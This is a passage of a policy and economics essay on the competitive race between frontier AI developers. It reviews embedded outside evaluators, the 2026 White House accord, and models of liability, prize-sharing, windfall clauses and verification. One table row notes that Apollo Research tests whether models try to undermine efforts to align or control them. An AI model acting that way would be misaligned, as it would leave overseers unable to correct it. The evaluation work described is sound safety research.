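METR was conducting its study of Anthropic when Amodei made his appeal, so the company was speeding up while its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A company in either game would have a reason to act this way if it expected its rivals to keep racing, though it may also be hypocrisy. The appeal had not yet led to visible restraint, even at Anthropic.

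### Outside evaluators

The promises about evaluators are easier to check than the promises about pace. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR can object to redactions in public.

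OpenAI followed on November 16, presenting agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the four have published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares their work with two of the arrangements at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
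|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow access, and it needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them | Six people for four months, with access to selected models |
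| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A six-week pilot on site |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

Critics think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise".

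OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the program plausibly meets OpenAI's obligations under the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. He still welcomes it, because nobody forced OpenAI to let in such credible evaluators.

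Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and experts worry about the companies choosing their own reviewers. In its separate study of how fast Anthropic is developing AI, METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which is an information hazard like the one in the race models.

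Rivals would benefit most from reliable news about each other's hidden progress. METR published its findings about Anthropic's pace on November 5, soon after the month it assessed. Regular reports this prompt could support pacing in the faster version of Fudenberg and Koh's example, where restraint breaks down once firms can hide models for more than about three months. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could become a shared source of information about them. But its work at OpenAI covers alignment and monitoring, and neither company has promised to slow down if METR reports that the other has done so.

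### The White House accord

The US government has chosen voluntary measures. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. On September 29, he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of xAI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company agrees to have: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks these controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits.

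The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. In the race models, the accord could raise the safety level of those who keep it, but it does not reduce the reward for arriving first.

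By early December, the companies had mostly agreed on dates for meeting their obligations under the accord. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They would have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and would aim to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). OpenAI counts its embedded assessments toward its obligations, so that part of the work had already begun.

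The accord also covers only some of the relevant developers. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which all received a D- or an F from the Future of Life Institute, have not signed it. As long as they remain several months behind, their absence may not matter much for how fast the frontier advances. It matters more for the risk that people will misuse systems that are already powerful enough to cause harm.

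On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Its stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". A government with that goal has a reason to improve safety when doing so would slow development only a little, but it will be reluctant to slow its own companies unless other countries slow theirs.

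Existing law may put more pressure on individual companies than the accord does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Clayton's group is considering how liability laws apply to AI. If such cases raise a developer's own loss from a disaster, L, its risk tolerance falls. For the cautious developer in the earlier table, raising L from 100 to 200 would reduce risk tolerance from 20% to about 13%.

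### Who benefits from a slowdown

Companies that call for rules may gain from them. Baker Botts reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create an anticompetitive "moat". Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace, so it had considerable commercial interests.

Rules can favor large companies because compliance has fixed costs. If audits and documentation cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. A startup might give up or sell itself to a larger competitor. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its policy and recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but legislatures may not follow that recommendation.

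Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends on what it restricts. A limit on the capability of the most advanced models holds back the leaders and lets everyone else catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader has to give up its lead before the two firms can pace together. A licensing system for training large models could have the opposite effect by keeping newcomers out while the leaders continue.

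The objection is therefore stronger against some proposals than others. The accord puts no burden on companies that did not sign it, and the employees asked in their statement for tools to pace the whole frontier but did not specify who would have to slow down. A commercial motive would be a reason to examine who would decide, who would be exempt and whether the leaders would give something up themselves, but it would not make the danger less real.

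### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

The other objection is that when leaders keep repeating that nobody can stop, each developer may become more certain that its rivals will continue. In the assurance game from the beginning, a developer holds back only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. Such talk could lower that confidence from 60% to 40%, and the developer would then race even though neither the danger nor the prize had changed.

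Anthropic withdrew an unconditional commitment from its policy because it thought that others would probably not match it. Its competitors could take the withdrawal as confirmation that no one will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument about countries when they object to treating a rival's choice as fixed.

The evidence that describing AI development as a race encourages racing is weak. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to race, and in a prisoner's dilemma they would race even if everyone spoke of cooperation. Several companies weakened their pledges over a similar period, but they may have been responding to the same competition rather than to each other's statements. Descriptions of a race can also support restraint. *Pacing the Frontier* describes the competitive pressure to explain why its signatories want help from governments.

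The effect of such statements probably depends on whether the developer names the conditions under which it would stop. Doing so tells rivals how they could help bring that about, while saying only that rivals will never stop gives them no reason to consider stopping. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a step toward naming such conditions, but it applies only if there is strong evidence about every competitor near the same level, and one careless or secretive company is enough to suspend it.

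## Rules and payments that change the race

The voluntary steps of 2026 did not reduce the reward for arriving first. Governments and companies could also try to change the race itself, and different proposals would change different parts of the race models.

| Part of the model | Measures | What they need in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of failure | Liability, bonds posted before a release | Money that someone can collect and an outside check on safety |
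| Prize | Windfall clauses, prize-sharing | A winner that cannot back out |
| Speed available | Limits on computing power, export controls, release standards | Control over hardware or releases |
| Number of rivals | Mergers, deals with laggards | Legal approval, or a bargain that both sides keep |
| What rivals can see | Inspections, outside evaluators | Access, and reports that arrive in time |

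### Making failure more expensive

In Tan's model, a shared disaster does not affect the choice between leading and following, but a penalty F that only the deployer of an unsafe system pays would. With the earlier values (I = 100, π = 0.8, D = 1,000 and S = 0), leading is better than following if V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)F) / π.

Without a penalty, this threshold is 125. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes a penalty of 2D, or 2,000, which raises the threshold to 500/0.8 = 625. A social planner would choose the same threshold, because that is where deployment starts to benefit the two developers as a pair.

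The arithmetic is right, but developers could still race at an expected loss. The penalty raises the value at which the leader breaks even from 375 to 875. If V is 700, a developer expects to lose 140 by deploying and 200 by following, so it deploys. A larger penalty moves the range in which this happens to higher values of V, but the range stays 250 wide. Tan's planner also counts only the harm to the two developers. If a disaster did another 10,000 of harm to everyone else, the penalty would have to be 12,000.

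Nobody could collect the money after a disaster that ended civilization, and a smaller disaster could bankrupt the developer. Tan therefore wants developers to post the money before they deploy, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account with an independent custodian. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. He expects the measure to work best for disasters that society would survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

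In Tan's text, the developer forfeits the bond if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong, but in the formula it forfeits the bond only if the system is unsafe. This affects how large the bond must be, because a sure loss of 400 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 2,000. Requiring a certificate could therefore allow a much smaller bond, provided that the certifier can recognize an unsafe system.

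Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to sustain pacing if they bore some of the losses to society. In their pacing example, a hazard of 1% a year made racing worth 14.3 years of current profit and pacing 12.5. A penalty F imposed when a disaster happens would lower the value of racing by F × λ/(r + λ), or 9% of F. To make pacing equally attractive, the penalty would have to be almost 20 years' profit, which is more than the company is worth. At a hazard of 1.5%, about six years' profit would be enough.

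Liability also works poorly when nobody can establish who caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition already encourages AI companies to prevent many kinds of accidents, because safety is often part of product quality, but that they neglect research into catastrophic risks. Liability would therefore add the most incentive for preventing catastrophes, but damages are also hardest to collect after them.

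The same penalty also affects developers differently. The table uses the four invented developers from the first section and adds F to the loss L in the formula for risk tolerance.

| Developer | Penalty that lowers its risk tolerance to 5% | Risk tolerance if the penalty is 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 600 | 5% |
| Minds disaster less | 700 | 5.7% |
| Believes the risk is lower | 600 | 5% |
| Has more to lose from coming second | 1,400 | 10% |

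A penalty designed for the cautious developer leaves the developer that fears coming second willing to take twice as much risk as the cautious one. It also doesn't correct the optimistic developer, which estimates the risk at a third of its true size and would release at a true risk of 15%. A risk limit enforced by an outside body would avoid both problems if that body measured the risk accurately.

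Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo reach a related conclusion in their 2024 study of firms that differ in risk aversion. They assume the regulator does not know what a firm will learn about the dangers of its technology. The policy with the best worst-case result is then to leave development untaxed up to a hard limit and stop it there. Without the limit, a firm that keeps finding weak reasons for optimism could continue for far too long.

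### Sharing the prize

A second-mover share of 40% also raises the preemption threshold to 625, since 100/((1 − 0.8) × 0.8) = 625. The leader then breaks even at 625 too, so sharing the prize eliminates the suicide region, which the penalty does not. In Tan's formula, the required share is

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

The best share rises with the cost of disaster but always stays below 50%. At 50%, each developer would rather let the other pay for deployment, which could delay even a safe system. Tan thinks sharing too much is better than sharing too little, because society can recover from a delay but not from an existential disaster.

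The harder problem is making the winner pay. Suppose two developers promise each other half of the prize, but each sees only a 50% chance that the winner will keep the promise. The expected share is then 25%, and the threshold is 250. They would have to be 80% confident to raise it to 625. They are least likely to be that confident in the case Tan assumes, where the first AGI dominates every field, because the winner might be able to ignore courts and treaties. If AGI were an ordinary product, courts could enforce the promise, but the runner-up would probably also keep a larger share without any promise.

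A windfall clause gives the money to the public instead of the rival. Companies that join promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner donates a share τ of the prize. Firms have an enmity w toward the donations, so they value a prize spent on good causes at 1 − w. The clause reduces their effective enmity from e to

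e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τw).

The table applies this to two firms that know each other's capabilities, with e = 1, μ = 1 and w = 0.2.

| Share donated | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 67% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 45% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 22% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

Each firm does best here if the winner gives everything away, because otherwise the race for the prize would probably end in disaster. Bova and colleagues find that, before a clear leader has emerged, such a clause can often guarantee full safety and make every firm better off. The benefits are largest when the race is most dangerous. Even after firms learn each other's capabilities, they rarely want to withdraw from it. In the example with full donation, only a leader more than 0.8 ahead would withdraw, and a lead that large occurs 4% of the time.

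Firms that stay out would benefit from the others' restraint, so Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined. This protects the members but lets a single holdout block the agreement. Bova and colleagues also argue that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, because all the firms gain so much from the agreement. But a firm that has won the race would gain by keeping the money, so the clause is credible only if someone can still stop the winner from doing that.

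### A broker for deals between laboratories

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary broker that would not need a government to enforce its rules. The broker would help laboratories share computing power, data and research results. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Laboratories would use the broker if the fee were lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. Laboratories that bypassed the broker would lose access to later deals.

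Such deals speed up development, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected harm from the acceleration. Suppose two laboratories each have a V of 200, growing at 50% a year, and a deal would add 5% to each, for a total gain of 20. By Kapelko's formula, the deal saves each laboratory 0.1 years, or 0.2 years in total. If the risk of disaster is 20% and falling by 10 percentage points a year, this adds two percentage points of risk. The fee is then 20 if D is 1,000, which uses up the whole gain, and 100 if D is 5,000, in which case neither laboratory would agree to the deal. Kapelko expects gains to be much larger than any reasonable fee, but this is true only if the value of AGI is high compared with the cost of a disaster.

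The research also has to improve safety more than capability. If too much of it makes AI more powerful, the broker cannot make the race safe by arranging more deals, and many deals can make it more dangerous. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects that pass a test showing that their results do not closely track general capability.

Even well-chosen research might not be enough. With I at 100, D at 1,000 and a second-mover share of 10%, the suicide region disappears only when the risk of disaster falls to 1.25%, and if the winner takes everything, the risk must fall to zero.

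National AI programs could ignore the broker. Kapelko thinks this would prevent little cooperation, because export controls and political hostility already block most deals between the United States and China. But a broker that works only within one country would not remove the pressure from abroad.

### Sharing knowledge with a laggard

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries with nuclear weapons share civilian nuclear technology with countries that agree not to develop such weapons. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a similar bargain between two states that are trying to develop transformative AI. The laggard stops its research, and the leader passes on one older discovery for each new one it makes. If either state breaks the deal, both race. Under the deal, the leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets tested technology without having to develop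 it. Accidents also become less frequent, because only one state is doing research.

The bargain can depend on how far ahead the leading state is. The table shows one of Stafford and Trager's examples, with the gap measured in discoveries.

| Gap | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Willing to share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 | Willing to share | Willing to stop | Agreement |
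| 3 or more | Prefers not to share | Willing to stop | Race |

A laggard close behind the leader has too good a chance of winning to give up, and one far behind is too small a threat to make the leader share. This happens when the stakes of transformative AI are high and ordinary AI research is moderately profitable. If ordinary research brings little profit, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out on its own. If ordinary research is very profitable, developers race however large the gap between them.

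Money would be a less reliable incentive than shared knowledge. The leader could stop paying installments once the laggard had fallen too far behind to resume the race, while a laggard paid in full upfront could keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the gap constant, so the laggard's threat to resume remains credible. Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can hold even if monitoring is imperfect. They expect small violations to matter little and large ones to require hiring and equipment that the other side would notice.

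The nuclear precedent is encouraging, since about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. However, promises of protection by nuclear-armed allies also helped, and critics think civilian assistance has spread weapons technology. Harmless knowledge may be harder to separate from dangerous knowledge in AI, because the same general-purpose model can do many kinds of work. Open-weight models also reduce what a leader can offer, since a laggard can already download systems that are only months behind the frontier.

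### Changing the number of firms and their resources

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, mergers would make the race safer because firms with the same resources would put less of them into speed. Limits on computing power or other resources always delay AGI, but they raise the risk of disaster when the number of firms is below the critical number. Dziuda suggests to UChicago Harris that governments could reduce the number of competitors and support those that remain. A government would first need to know whether the number of firms was above or below the critical number.

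Firms can also benefit from committing to a slower, safer approach. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm spends 21% of its resources on speed. If one commits to 10%, the other's best reply is to cut its share to 13%.

| | Neither commits | One firm commits to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk of disaster | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| Expected payoff of the committed firm | – | −0.21 |
| Expected payoff of the other firm | −0.36 | −0.09 |

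Both firms do better than the −0.36 each would get without a commitment, but the uncommitted firm gains more. The committed firm would now like to spend more on speed, so the commitment works only if its rival believes it cannot be reversed.

The final option is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it can offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful, but the effect on private firms depends on the model. If a public project with five times the resources of either firm joins the two in the example and spends 5% of its resources on speed, the overall risk falls to 7.5% because the public project wins 37% of the time. However, the private firms spend slightly more on speed than before. A small public project would help less because it would seldom win.

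### Waiting periods and release standards

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Qi (2026) compares two ways of regulating releases. In the model, two firms' systems become better and safer as development continues, but the first to release gets a larger share of the market. A minimum quality standard can make both firms wait until the date that is best for society. A mandatory waiting period between announcement and release would make firms race to announce first. Qi assumes that firms cannot improve a system during the wait, as with a drug under regulatory review.

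Suppose a system approaches its maximum quality at a rate of 100% a year, the discount rate is 10% and the first firm gets 70% of the market. Without regulation, the firms release after 4.6 months, at 32% of maximum quality. With a three-month waiting period, Qi's result implies that they announce after 1.6 months, at 12% of maximum quality, and still release after 4.6 months. The rule therefore makes the systems worse without delaying them.

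This result may not follow from the model. A waiting period for both firms reduces every payoff Qi gives by the same proportion, which seems to leave the best announcement date unchanged. The firms would then announce after 4.6 months and release three months later at the same quality as before. Announcing early makes more sense if a firm has to meet a fixed date, such as a rival's scheduled launch. A waiting period could also improve safety if developers used it to fix problems that evaluators found.

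A quality standard also has practical problems. Qi notes that the European Union has struggled to agree on technical standards for its AI Act, and that a vague standard may simply delay releases. Firms could also release first in countries without such a standard.

### Who an agreement has to include

A measure can fail to delay deployment if it leaves out one developer. If the penalty of 2,000 applies to only one of the two developers in Tan's model, that developer's threshold rises to 625, but its rival's stays at 125. The rival still deploys as soon as V exceeds 125, so the penalty affects who deploys first but doesn't delay the first deployment.

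The threshold model shows which members an agreement needs. Its three developers, A, B and C, accept risks of 1%, 2% and 5%. Members of the agreement promise to release only once the risk has fallen to 1%, which takes 6.0 years. The table shows the first release by any developer, member or not.

| Members | C can already build the system | C needs five years | C needs seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
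| None | C, 2.8 years, 5% risk | B, 4.6 years, 2% | B, 4.6 years, 2% |
| A and B | C, 2.8 years, 5% | C, 5.0 years, 1.6% | A and B, 6.0 years, 1% |
| A and C | B, 4.6 years, 2% | B, 4.6 years, 2% | B, 4.6 years, 2% |
| B and C | All, 6.0 years, 1% | All, 6.0 years, 1% | A and B, 6.0 years, 1% |

An agreement between A and B, the two most cautious developers, does not change the date of the first release if C already has the system. It also helps C, whose head start over B grows from 1.8 to 3.2 years. If C joins but B stays out, B sets the date. Once B and C have joined, adding A changes nothing, because A would have waited anyway. An agreement therefore has to include every developer that could build the system before the members' release date and would accept more risk than the members would.

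An agreement may need more members over time. If a fourth developer with a risk tolerance of 10% could build the system immediately, it would release after 1.4 years even if A, B and C had all signed. An agreement could free its members from their promise when an outsider gets close, but the members might then start preparing to race before the outsider arrived.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may be reluctant to accept safety measures that slow development if they think others are not adopting comparable ones. Chinese models follow American ones closely, so an agreement that covers only American companies might hold back the frontier for less than a year. The delay could be longer if Chinese progress depends partly on American models and research.

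### What verification and export controls would have to do

Verification must detect a violation early enough for the other members to respond. If C could prepare a release in six weeks, annual inspections would usually come too late to help A and B, even if the inspectors never made a mistake. Tan suggests monitoring computing hardware, independent safety audits and requirements that developers be able to explain how their systems work. Monitoring hardware could reveal a large training run in progress, but it would reveal less about a developer that had finished training and was deciding whether to skip its safety tests.

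Verification must also avoid false alarms. Suppose inspectors check each of three members every month, and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation. The chance of at least one false alarm within five years is 84%. If any alarm led the members to race permanently, the agreement would probably collapse even if nobody cheated. If a second, independent check with the same error rate had to confirm each alarm, the chance of a confirmed false alarm over the same period would fall to about 2%.

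Monitoring could also make a laggard panic near the end of the race, so Tan recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, which would give the laggard less to lose by waiting.

Export controls on advanced chips could make up for incomplete membership by slowing a developer outside the agreement. For the agreement between A and B to hold, the controls would have to keep C from building the system until year six. If C would otherwise need five years, the controls would have to delay it by one year. They would come too late if C could already build the system. They also do little against an outsider that copies a finished model.

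Controls give the leaders more time, but the leaders have to use it for safety. In the last column of the table, C is too far behind to matter, yet without an agreement B still releases at a 2% risk. Controls can make a hostile laggard more willing to gamble on an unsafe system, as in the model of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. They also restrict the technology that a leader could offer in a bargain like the one in *The IAEA Solution*.

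### Competition law

Companies that agree to delay their products may break competition law, even if their aim is safety. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A court could reject a similar argument from AI companies that agreed on a release date. European Union law allows agreements that restrict competition if they bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefits and meet other conditions.

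The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing information about security flaws or developing common safety tests restricts competition less than fixing release dates or limiting the size of models. Each company can also adopt a safety policy on its own, and US law generally lets rivals lobby together for regulation. If a legislature sets the standard, the companies do not need an agreement. A government could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law, but it would have to prevent companies from using them to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

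Mergers create a more direct conflict, because competition authorities normally want more rivals, while both Qi and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more rivals make the race worse. A merger would also give fewer people control over a powerful technology and could raise prices, and these harms count against any gain in safety. In Qi's model, a well-chosen release standard achieves the socially best release date while both firms still compete, so a government that can enforce such a standard has less reason to accept a merger for safety.
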